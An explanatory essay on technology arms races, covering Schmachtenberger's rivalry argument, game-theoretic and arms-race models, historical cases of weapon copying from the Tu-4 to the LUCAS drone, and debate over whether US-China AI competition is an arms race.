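# Technology arms races between rival groups: how rivals copy each other and what the race does to safety

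## What does the argument about rivalry and exponential technology say?

In a technology arms race, rival groups such as states, armies or companies try to get ahead of one another by building more capable technology, and each side's gains give the others a reason to build more. Britain and Germany competed this way with battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union later did so with nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) counts two simultaneous races in artificial intelligence (AI), one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, the United States and China.

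Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, a group that works on the quality of public debate, argues that if rival groups keep competing while their technology grows exponentially, civilisation destroys itself, whichever group is ahead and whichever technology does the damage. This goes further than the usual complaint that arms races waste money and may lead to war. He has made the case mostly in long interviews, including The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. An unsigned web page, Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, puts the claim in one line: "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." A "generator function" here is an underlying cause that keeps producing particular dangers. Rivalry is the one that concerns arms races, but Schmachtenberger also worries about others, such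 as fragile man-made systems replacing natural ones that repair themselves.

### The argument in steps

1. Groups play rivalrous games. A rivalrous game is a contest in which one group can gain at the expense of another group or of something that everyone shares, such as clean air or the fish in the sea. The group a person belongs to and favours is the in-group, and the people outside it are the out-group. A win need not always cost somebody else something. It is enough that the players reserve the right to win that way.
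2. One group deploys a new technology that gives it an edge.
3. The other groups see the technology, reverse-engineer it (work out how it is made by studying it or its behaviour) and make their own variations on it.
4. The edge shrinks or disappears, but the power stays. Every group can now do more than before, and the next contest starts from there. Schmachtenberger compares this to a ratchet, which turns in one direction only.
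5. Since the players win partly by harming each other or what they share, more power means more harm. If the power grows exponentially, so does the harm, while the world that has to absorb it stays the same size.
6. At some point the harm exceeds what the world can bear, and the winners go down with the losers.

Schmachtenberger also treats it as settled that nobody can un-invent or stop exponential technology, which leaves rivalry as the only thing people could change. He concludes that humanity must find a way of living without any rivalry, and he accepts that this would affect even institutions as basic as nation states and private property.

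On the podcast Future Thinkers, Schmachtenberger distinguishes the direct harm that players do to each other from the indirect harm they do to everyone when they compete for scarce resources, leave their pollution for others to deal with, or spread false information to protect an advantage. So a race can do damage even if nobody fires a weapon. He thinks drones and engineered diseases are the same kind of thing as catapults and cannon, but far more powerful.

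### Exponential growth in a finite world

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The standard example is Moore's law, which The Consilience Project's *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (2022) describes as the number of transistors on a microchip doubling every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's arithmetic. After twenty years, ten doublings have multiplied the count by 1,024, and after forty years it has multiplied by a little over a million. If the count had instead grown by its starting number every two years, it would be only 21 times that number after forty years.

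The same essay objects to stretching Moore's law into a general law of progress. Strictly defined, an exponential technology is one whose measured power multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period. Schmachtenberger and his circle use the term more loosely. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* puts AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) in this class, but it emphasizes that all three might come to reproduce or rebuild themselves, in which case an accident could be enough to end everything.

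Because the world is finite (step 5), harm that keeps growing exponentially will eventually exceed what the world can absorb. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the harm from rivalry doubles every ten years, and that the world can absorb a thousand times as much as it suffers today. Harm then reaches the limit in about a century. If the world can absorb twice that much, harm reaches the limit only ten years later. In general, if H is the harm today, K the limit and T the doubling time, the time left is T × log₂(K/H), so doubling the world's tolerance adds only one doubling time. Schmachtenberger does not write this down as a formula, but he makes a similar point to Rutt when he says that preventing one particular disaster gains little time, because the same underlying cause soon produces another.

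### Lions and gazelles

Competition is much older than technology, and it is common in nature, which has not destroyed itself. An obvious objection to Schmachtenberger is that human rivalry is no different. He answers with a comparison to lions and gazelles, and gives much of the credit for this answer to a colleague, Forrest Landry.

Animals change through genetic mutations, which radiation, copying errors and viruses cause at roughly the same rate in lions and gazelles. If some lions become a little faster, they catch the slower gazelles. The faster gazelles survive and breed, so the next generation is faster too. Although individual lions and gazelles are enemies, lions as a species need gazelles. The abilities of both species rise slowly and together, and neither gets far enough ahead to wipe out the other.

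Toolmaking removed that brake. An animal may notice that one stone cuts better than another, but a human can understand why, form the idea of sharpness, and try to make something sharper. Ideas change far faster than genes, and they change in one place without changing everywhere else. Schmachtenberger asks his listener to imagine lions that become a thousand times faster before the gazelles can adapt at all. The lions eat every gazelle and then starve. He thinks people already have roughly this advantage over much of the living world, and as an example he compares a fishing boat with a mile-long net to a killer whale.

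Technology also upsets the balance of power among humans. The strongest lion is perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as strong as an average one, but Schmachtenberger says a president's capacity to kill is billions of times an ordinary person's, or more.

Copying affects these two imbalances differently. When rivals copy a weapon, they restore some balance between one group and another. They don't restore the balance between all the groups together and the world they live in, because other species cannot copy human technology. Schmachtenberger thinks copying makes this second imbalance worse because it gives more groups the same power.

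### Leaders, followers and what there is to copy in AI

The leader in a race is the developer or country with the most capable technology, and a follower is any developer or country behind it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first had it to others by any route, including sale, publication, theft, reverse engineering, and engineers changing jobs. Reverse engineering is not always enough to reproduce a technology, because part of what a leader has is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and that blueprints don't contain.

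It is less obvious what a rival would have to copy in AI than in a ship or a bomb. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. Developers set up a large network of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions. They then train it by feeding it text, images or other data while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. The resulting numbers, called weights, hold practically everything the model has learned. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable machines can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers see only the answers. Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic a developer's chips can do in a given time. Training a leading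 model takes an enormous amount of it, and serving the finished model to millions of users takes a great deal more. A follower may therefore lack the weights, the chips or the know-how. These spread differently, since weights can be copied in minutes but each chip has to be manufactured.

Schmachtenberger first treated AI as one case among many. By 2023, in organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a conversation with the podcaster Nate Hagens, the theme was how AI speeds up the other risks and adds its own.

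### Why the players do not simply stop

Schmachtenberger argues that rivals stay in the race, even if they can all see where it leads, because they are in what he calls a multipolar trap. In such a trap, an action that is bad for everyone in the long run gives whoever takes it such an advantage in the short run that the others must follow or lose. He gives Rutt the example of a firm that cuts its costs by no longer cleaning up its waste. Its competitors do the same to keep up, and eventually the fish are dead and everyone is worse off. He says that if one side builds AI weapons, the others have to build them too. On a later podcast, The Great Simplification, he describes the Sabbath as an old rule against such a trap. Anyone who works on the day of rest gets ahead, so soon everyone has to work on it, unless the law forbids it for all.

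The simplest model of a trap like this has two players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

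Put two rival groups in place of the robbers, and let each choose between holding back a dangerous technology and building it:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Group holds back | Second-best outcome for both | Worst for the group, best for the rival |
| Group builds | Best for the group, worst for the rival | Third-best outcome for both |

Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (the temptation to build alone), R (the reward for joint restraint), P (the punishment when both build) and S (the sucker's payoff for holding back alone). The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Each side does better by building, whether its rival holds back (T > R) or builds (P > S). So both build and get P, though both prefer R.

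That reasoning is sound if the players play the game only once. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into constant betrayal. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that cooperation can last when the rounds go on indefinitely, because each player can punish a betrayal in the next round. Much of the later literature is about when this works.

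The prisoner's dilemma assumes greed, since each side would most like to be the only one that builds, but states can end up in a race without it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account. In a security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw it as a weapon that could only be used against them. Jervis compares this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, which all of them prefer, but one who runs after a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest. No hunter wants to cheat, but one will leave his post if he fears that another will.

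Jervis argues that what matters most is how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state can wait and see if it would survive being cheated, but otherwise it has to act on suspicion. Americans argued about the hydrogen bomb in these terms. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

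Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author reasons that Britain gains if only Britain builds, and is much worse off if only Russia does. If both build, the railways cancel out and both countries have spent a good deal of money. He concludes that Britain should build but, as Jervis notes, never mentions the case in which neither country does.

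### Law, secrecy and safety

Rutt presses the moderate alternative that governments could restrain the race with taxes and rules, as they have restrained other markets. Schmachtenberger replies that a law in one country still leaves countries trapped in competition with each other. Rutt suggests a tariff on countries that don't adopt the rules. Schmachtenberger answers that other buyers will trade with those countries anyway, and that voters will tire of a rule that makes their own country fall behind. He says a world authority would not help either, because it would need the power to coerce its members, and no one can coerce a state that has nuclear weapons. He adds that knowledge is an advantage, so rivals hide what they know and mislead each other, which makes any agreement harder to reach and to check.

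He separately claims that showing a technology will do no harm in the long run takes vastly more work than inventing it. He compares invention to computer science problems that remain manageable as they get bigger, and safety analysis to "NP-hard" problems, which appear to need an explosively growing amount of work. He asserts this to Rutt without deriving it. If he is right, a developer in a hurry will always be tempted to skip the safety analysis.

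### What has to be true

The argument depends on five claims, each of which could be true or false on its own. First, rivalry must speed technology up, or at least keep it moving faster than people can learn to handle it. Second, rivals must copy one another soon enough that the first to get a technology does not win and end the contest. Third, competition must erode safety, so that a developer with a rival close behind takes less care than one without. Fourth, agreement must fail, even among players who understand the trap and meet repeatedly. Fifth, the result must be catastrophe, which follows from the other four only if harm keeps growing along with power.

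## Does rivalry between groups make technology advance faster?

Schmachtenberger assumes that rivalry between groups makes their technology advance faster. This might happen because people like to see their own side ahead, or because a group with an armed neighbour has little choice but to keep up. Psychologists have studied the first reason, while economists and scholars of war have mostly studied the second.

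### Taking sides over nothing

Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested how little it takes for people to favour their own group. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports that he asked boys of 14 and 15 to guess how many dots they saw on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned the boys to groups at random, but told each boy privately that his answers had determined his group. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only which group each recipient was in. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning adds that the boys never gave money to themselves, so none of them could profit directly from favouring his own group.

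Each boy had to pick one pair of amounts from a list. One list ran from 7 points for a boy in his own group and 1 for a boy in the other, through 13 points each, to 19 for his own group and 25 for the other. The last pair gives both recipients the most points, while the first gives both the fewest but puts his own group furthest ahead.

The boys consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the total paid to the two recipients. In *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, published in Scientific American, Tajfel concluded that merely dividing people into groups was apparently enough to make them discriminate. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, a 2025 study found the same favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though it was much stronger in some than in others. Reminding people of loyalty or competition tends to strengthen this favouritism, and reminding them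 of equality weakens it.

Caring about the margin over a rival affects the choice between holding back a technology and building it. Suppose two evenly matched groups care only about that margin. It is zero whether both hold back or both build, so neither gains from joint restraint, and each will build in the hope of a lead. Most people presumably care about the total as well as the margin, which brings them back to something like the prisoner's dilemma. Choices about pocket money may also be a poor guide to choices about weapons.

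Fighting for a group is a far greater sacrifice than sharing out points unfairly, so it needs a different explanation. Choi and Bowles (2007) offer one in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. They define altruism as helping one's own group to one's own disadvantage, and parochialism as hostility to other groups. Each trait alone is a handicap. Altruists make sacrifices for benefits that everyone in the group shares, and parochial people miss out on peaceful exchange with their neighbours. Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 people who could inherit either trait, both or neither. Only people with both traits fought. The side with more fighters was more likely to win, and the winners' children resettled the losers' land.

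The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people had each trait, and about a quarter of the meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% had each trait, and three-quarters of the meetings were hostile. Switches between the two states were rare, but could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars were most common when only 40 to 70% of people were fighters, because groups were then more often unequal, and evenly matched groups tended to avoid war.

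Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found such genes. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, report that most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible, though it might still describe attitudes that people learn. They tested this on, among others, 193 supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, who could put money into a pool that helped their own side and hurt the other. Fans who were generous to others put in more, and so did fans who favoured their own side over the rival. But these two attitudes, together with age and gender, explained only about 12% of the variation in contributions. Across their studies, people's bias also depended on which out-group they had in mind, which existing models didn't predict.

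People take sides easily, but how hostile they become depends on the rival and on what others encourage. This evidence doesn't show that rivalry improves technology, and the fighters in Choi and Bowles's simulation never invent anything.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, left feelings mostly to one side and modelled how two groups react to each other's weapons. If x and y are the amounts of arms the two groups have, his equations are:

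dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two stocks of arms grow. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each group reacts to the other's arms, and m and n measure how much the cost of its own arms holds each group back. The constants g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would make a group arm even if the other had no weapons.

Whether arms levels settle or grow without limit depends on how strongly each group responds to the other. Suppose the first group adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The second group adds arms until the extra cost balances the extra fear, which happens at b/n units. The first group then adds a/m units for each of those, so its original unit leads it to add another ab/mn units. Arms levels settle if ab is less than mn, because each response is smaller than the one before, and grow without limit if ab is greater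 than mn.

If the groups are identical and start level, then x = y and both equations reduce to dx/dt = (a − m)x + g. With a = 0.9 and m = 0.5, and leaving g aside, arms grow at a rate of 0.4 a year and double about every 1.7 years. With a = 0.3, m = 0.5 and g = 1, growth stops when 0.2x = 1, so each group settles at 5. If neither group reacted to the other, each would settle at 2, so in this second case rivalry makes both groups two and a half times as heavily armed but doesn't produce exponential growth.

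Richardson compared his model with the combined defence spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He left out Britain, which was then racing Germany to build the new dreadnought battleships. Each year's increase was close to 0.73 times the amount by which the total exceeded £194 million. Taken literally, this means the four countries would have disarmed if they had spent £6 million less in 1909, but four yearly increases are weak evidence for that conclusion.

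The equations also leave out technology. Their variables are the number of weapons or the amount of money spent, and more money may buy better weapons or just more of the old kind.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Economists' models of firms racing for a patent or a market describe invention better. Their main finding is that the gap between the rivals matters a great deal.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole describe a winner-take-all contest. If each firm can see the other's progress, and a follower can only catch up by repeating the leader's work, even a small lead may end the competition. The follower knows that the leader can match any extra effort and stay in front, so it gives up to save money. The leader, no longer under pressure, can then slow down. The firms keep competing if leapfrogging is possible,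 meaning that the follower can overtake before the leader can respond, perhaps because the leader notices too late or because one discovery makes the earlier steps unnecessary.

Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) models a race in which progress depends partly on luck. The firms work hardest when they are close together. Once a gap opens, the leader works harder than the follower, so the gap tends to widen.

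*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Aghion and colleagues, compared British firms' patents with the strength of competition in their industries between 1973 and 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, making an inverted U on a graph. Aghion and colleagues explain this shape by two opposing effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that two firms with equally good technology each earn 10 when competition is mild and 2 when it is fierce, while a firm that gets ahead earns 15 either way. Getting ahead is worth an extra 5 under mild competition and an extra 13 under fierce competition, so fierce competition gives level firms more reason to invent. But a follower that earns nothing and hopes to draw level would gain 10 under mild competition and only 2 under fierce competition, so fierce competition gives it less reason to try. The first effect is stronger when competition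 is low, and the second is stronger when it is high.

Copying keeps rivals close, which makes them push each other harder, but it also makes an invention less valuable to whoever develops it first. Schmachtenberger mentions only the first effect. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the follower automatically copies the leader's previous technology whenever the leader moves on. The leader therefore can't get more than one step ahead and has no reason to invest until the follower catches up.

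It isn't obvious how far this carries over to armies. A firm that drops out of a race loses a market, but its owners can put their money into something else. A state, Jervis argues, most fears being unable to survive a rival's success, so it may keep racing even when it is so far behind that a firm would quit.

### Ten thousand years of weapons, and one war

The longest record comes from *Rise of the war machines*, by Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021). They used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, to follow military technology in 35 small areas around the world over almost 10,000 years. Their sample contains 373 societies, from independent villages to empires. They coded 46 technologies as present or absent in each society, then combined these codes into measures of the society's metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications.

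Military technology changed with the size of the world's population, how well connected an area was to others, and the arrival of iron-working and horse riding. A state's own population, the size of its territory and the sophistication of its government played no major role.

The population result can be explained without rivalry. Turchin and colleagues take it from an older theory of technology in general, which they write as dT/dt = kNT, where T is the level of technology, N is the world's population and k is a constant. More people means more possible inventors, and more existing inventions means more to build on. Even without an arms race, the equation gives exponential growth in technology if N stays fixed, and faster than exponential growth if N rises.

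Rivalry may be part of how connection between societies matters. Turchin and colleagues argue that once a weapon had proved effective, nearby societies had to adopt it or be left behind. Nomads on the Eurasian steppe combined horse riding with powerful bows and iron-tipped arrows. The farming societies to their south gradually adopted cavalry, and developed better armour, crossbows and fortifications against it. This is a good example of what Schmachtenberger has in mind. But Turchin and colleagues measured connection by an area's distance from the Silk Routes, the trade routes across Asia, and traders carried useful ideas as well as news of dangerous neighbours. They also recorded whether a society used a weapon widely, regardless of who had invented it, so their study is better evidence about how weapons spread than about how fast people invent them.

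The Second World War allows a closer look at invention because the money for research arrived so suddenly. The US government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which funded work on radar, the mass production of penicillin and much else. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions the office funded. They found that the spending created technology clusters across the country, with more high-technology businesses and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, also describes a surge in wartime patents.

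Gross and Sampat also found that the war permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies the office had funded. This kind of effect seems to me the easiest to attribute to rivalry.

A government at war chooses what its scientists work on with the enemy in mind. It is harder to tell whether the country invents more in total than it would in peacetime, because engineers working on radar are not working on something else. A government could also spend as much on research without an enemy, though the American government had never done so before the Second World War.

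### The missile gap

Richardson's two groups always know how well armed the other is. Real groups have to guess, and they react to the guess.

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach another continent and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his campaign for president. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate of the current number to between 10 and 25. The true number is usually put at four. The United States was ahead, with several dozen already, and it went on to deploy more than a thousand.

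Richardson's equations show how much such a mistake can matter. Take the case in which arms settled at 5, with a = 0.3, m = 0.5 and g = 1, and suppose each group believes the other has twice as many weapons as it really has. Each then reacts as if a were 0.6. Because this is greater than m, arms grow without limit instead of settling, and eventually double about every seven years.

### Is AI an arms race?

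Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now works at the Center for a New American Security, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. Scholars use the term for unusually high defence spending driven by competition between two countries. Bloomberg journalists found that AI accounted for about 1% of the US defence budget, and Scharre said this means AI isn't even a priority.

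His test may measure the wrong spending, though. Most of the money in AI is private, and according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. None of that counts as defence spending, even if the companies justify it by pointing to China.

Scharre thinks the real contest between the American and Chinese militaries is over adopting AI. A lead of six to twelve months by American developers over Chinese ones would not help the US military if it were five or ten years behind those American developers in using AI. He says that with tanks and aircraft, too, working out how to use the new machine mattered more than getting it first.

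Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives competition a larger role. In his view, technology only makes new choices possible, and military and economic competition pushes people to take them. His example is Japan, which had deliberately limited its technology for centuries when Commodore Perry arrived with American steam warships in 1853. Japan could not resist them, and within 15 years it had begun a desperate effort to catch up. Dafoe thinks people can still influence who develops a technology and what they use it for first, so not everything is inevitable.

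Dafoe's account suggests that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology more than its invention. He points out that researchers had the basic ideas behind neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, long before computing power was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, somebody was likely to make the breakthrough. If he is right, a race can't bring a discovery forward much unless it gets people to pay for the computing power sooner.

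He and Scharre disagree less than it first appears. Scharre also worries about an arms race in speed, in which armed forces hand decisions to machines because their enemies have done so. This would be a race even if neither side's budget grew. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked what America would do if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

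Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance group GovAI, argues that American fears of China go beyond the evidence. Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet people in Washington keep saying China is about to catch up. They point to its engineers, electricity and data. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for China's lack of advanced chips. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so developers in both countries train largely on the same Western material.

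Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies suggested that a bigger lead was always better. In Richardson's terms, this goal behaves more like the constant g than the reaction a, because a country that wants the largest possible lead will keep building even if its rival stops.

Transformer adds that AI companies have promoted the idea of a race because it helps them win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI and is mostly about using AI in industry. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing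 power into one place, as a serious national AGI project would require. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it.

Even a mistaken belief in a race could help start one. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. It came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, where one Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

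## How have rivals copied weapons, and when has copying failed?

Schmachtenberger's argument also depends on rivals copying each other fairly quickly. Weapons are a good test of this because historians can often determine when and how each side acquired them.

A technology can reach a rival by several routes:

- Proof that it can be done. Once one side has made a thing work, its rivals know they won't waste their money on something impossible.
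- Open publication, in journals, patents, manuals or the press.
- Purchase, sometimes with a licence and lessons from the seller.
- A captured specimen.
- Spies, who now include hackers.
- People who move. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both took German rocket engineers home with them.
- Independent invention. In the 1930s Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each developed a jet engine without the other's help.

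Most of the famous cases involve more than one of these.

### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers, damaged or short of fuel after raids on Japanese targets, landed in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. The B-29 had pressurised cabins and remote-controlled guns, and was far more advanced than any Soviet bomber. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy it.

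Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft to pieces, flew another and kept the third intact for reference. They measured and drew about 100,000 parts. Even the aluminium skin was hard to copy, because American mills rolled it in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills worked in millimetres. A slightly thicker sheet added weight and a slightly thinner one might be too weak, so the engineers had to recalculate the strength of one piece after another. Hundreds of factories had to learn to make new materials and instruments. Tupolev used Soviet engines and guns.

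The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. Copying was no faster than inventing had been, since Boeing had also needed about two years from ordering prototypes to a first flight, and about four to get the B-29 into combat. But Soviet industry probably couldn't have designed such an aircraft in 1945, and it applied what it learned to later bombers. The Tu-4 itself arrived late. In 1951 Soviet-built MiG-15 jets did so much damage to B-29s over Korea that the US Air Force stopped sending the bombers out by day, and American jets could have done the same to the Tu-4.

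### The atomic bomb

The Soviet bomb project began on a small scale in 1943, with help from spies in Britain and the United States. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that would be dropped on Nagasaki two months later. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August, Stalin gave the project almost unlimited resources. The US government published the Smyth Report that month, an official history that described the main ways of producing the explosive material but left out the bomb's design.

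On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. A committee of the US Congress had said in 1951 that it saved at least 18 months. The main obstacle was uranium. The bomb needed plutonium, which is made in reactors, and the reactors needed far more uranium than the Soviet Union had mined. Soviet teams found over 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the weapon, later recalled hearing that this saved about a year, which would be almost as much time as the spying saved.

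The scientists also could not simply trust what the spies sent. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, suspected that the Americans were planting false information, so Soviet physicists repeated many of the measurements, often without knowing that someone in the building already had the answers. Even with the spies' help, the Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first working reactor to its first test, one month longer than the Americans.

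By 1949 the Soviet designers had a better bomb of their own in mind, but they tested a copy of the American bomb first because they knew it would work. Their own design, which they tested in 1951, was lighter and nearly twice as powerful.

### The Sidewinder

The Sidewinder, an American missile that steers towards the heat of a jet engine, entered service in 1956 after about ten years of development. In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots used it to shoot down Chinese MiG-17s, the first aircraft brought down by guided air-to-air missiles. According to the usual story, one missile lodged in a MiG without exploding, the pilot flew home with it, and China eventually passed it to the Soviet Union. Another account credits Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force colonel who spied for Moscow. Both could be true. By about 1961 Soviet fighters carried a copy, the K-13.

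The Sidewinder was unusually easy to copy because its inventor, William McLean, had kept it as simple as he could. It still contained ideas that were new to Soviet engineers, such as small wheels on the tail fins that spin in the airstream and stop the missile from rolling. One of the engineers later compared studying it to a university course. China then copied the Soviet version, the K-13, and North Vietnamese pilots fired K-13s at American aircraft in the 1960s.

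By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had the R-73, a short-range missile that a pilot could aim by turning his head. Western air forces examined it in 1990, when a reunified Germany inherited East German fighters that carried it, and found it better than their own Sidewinders. This is almost exactly the sequence Schmachtenberger describes.

### The Shahed drone

In the latest case, the United States was the copier. It copied Iran's Shahed-136, a small, slow, propeller-driven drone that flies to a target and explodes. Much of the drone's technology already came from elsewhere. Its engine is a copy of a German one, and investigators who took wrecks apart in Ukraine found mostly ordinary commercial electronics.

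Russia began firing Iran's Shahed drones at Ukraine in September 2022 and soon arranged to build them at Yelabuga, east of Moscow. Under leaked plans, Russian workers would first assemble Iranian kits, then make the airframes, and finally make nearly everything. The plans called for 6,000 drones by 2025. According to FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm*, the factory now makes as many as 5,500 Gerans, the Russian version, each month.

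Jacobs, in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a small Pentagon team took apart a Shahed drone recovered in Ukraine to copy it. Former officials said the US military had not knowingly copied a foreign weapon for its own use since a Soviet pontoon bridge about half a century ago. The resulting drone, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), costs between $10,000 and $55,000, while a Tomahawk cruise missile costs at least $2 million.

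LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, was first shown publicly in July 2025, according to *SpektreWorks LUCAS* (Parsch, 2025). It first saw combat on 28 February 2026, in American strikes on Iran. Iran responded with a wave of Shaheds, as Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026) reports. LUCAS differs from the original in range and control. It can fly 800 km and the Shahed 2,400 km, according to *Произведено в САЩ* ("Made in the USA"), from the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, but LUCAS operators can redirect it by satellite in mid-flight and send it after moving targets.

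American officials told the Journal that LUCAS strikes contributed to an 83% fall in Iranian drone attacks early in the war. The Americans were also firing Tomahawks, so it is hard to know how much of the fall LUCAS caused. In March the Pentagon announced plans for mass production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). In November the company Machina won a $9 million contract to show that its robots can build the drones at remote sites, according to Howard Altman's *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (2026).

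Iran or its allies may also get hold of the copy. Militarnyi's *LUCAS* mentions a video, online by 2 March, that shows one of the copies lying in the Iraqi desert.

### Why a stealth fighter is harder than a battleship

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli think cases like the Tu-4 and the K-13 have misled people about advanced weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them is now much harder than a century ago, even though globalisation and hacking have made information easier to get. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million.

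More parts means more ways for parts to interfere with each other. In a jet engine, a tenth of a millimetre can matter, and three screws that stand slightly proud of the surface can spoil a stealth aircraft's invisibility to radar. A copier therefore needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled workers and past experience to make use of what it learns. The Soviet Union once obtained information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but its milling machines weren't accurate enough to cut them. (It later got better machines from a Japanese company, in breach of Western export rules.)

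One test of the argument compares two attempts to copy a rival's weapons. The first is Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, which Britain commissioned in 1906. She was faster than earlier battleships, had the firepower of two or three of them, and made every other navy's fleet obsolete. Germany had only about a decade of serious experience in building warships. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, had held back research on turbines and resisted bigger ships because they cost more. Yet Germany had battleships of the same kind within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot about equally well, with 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hitting their targets.

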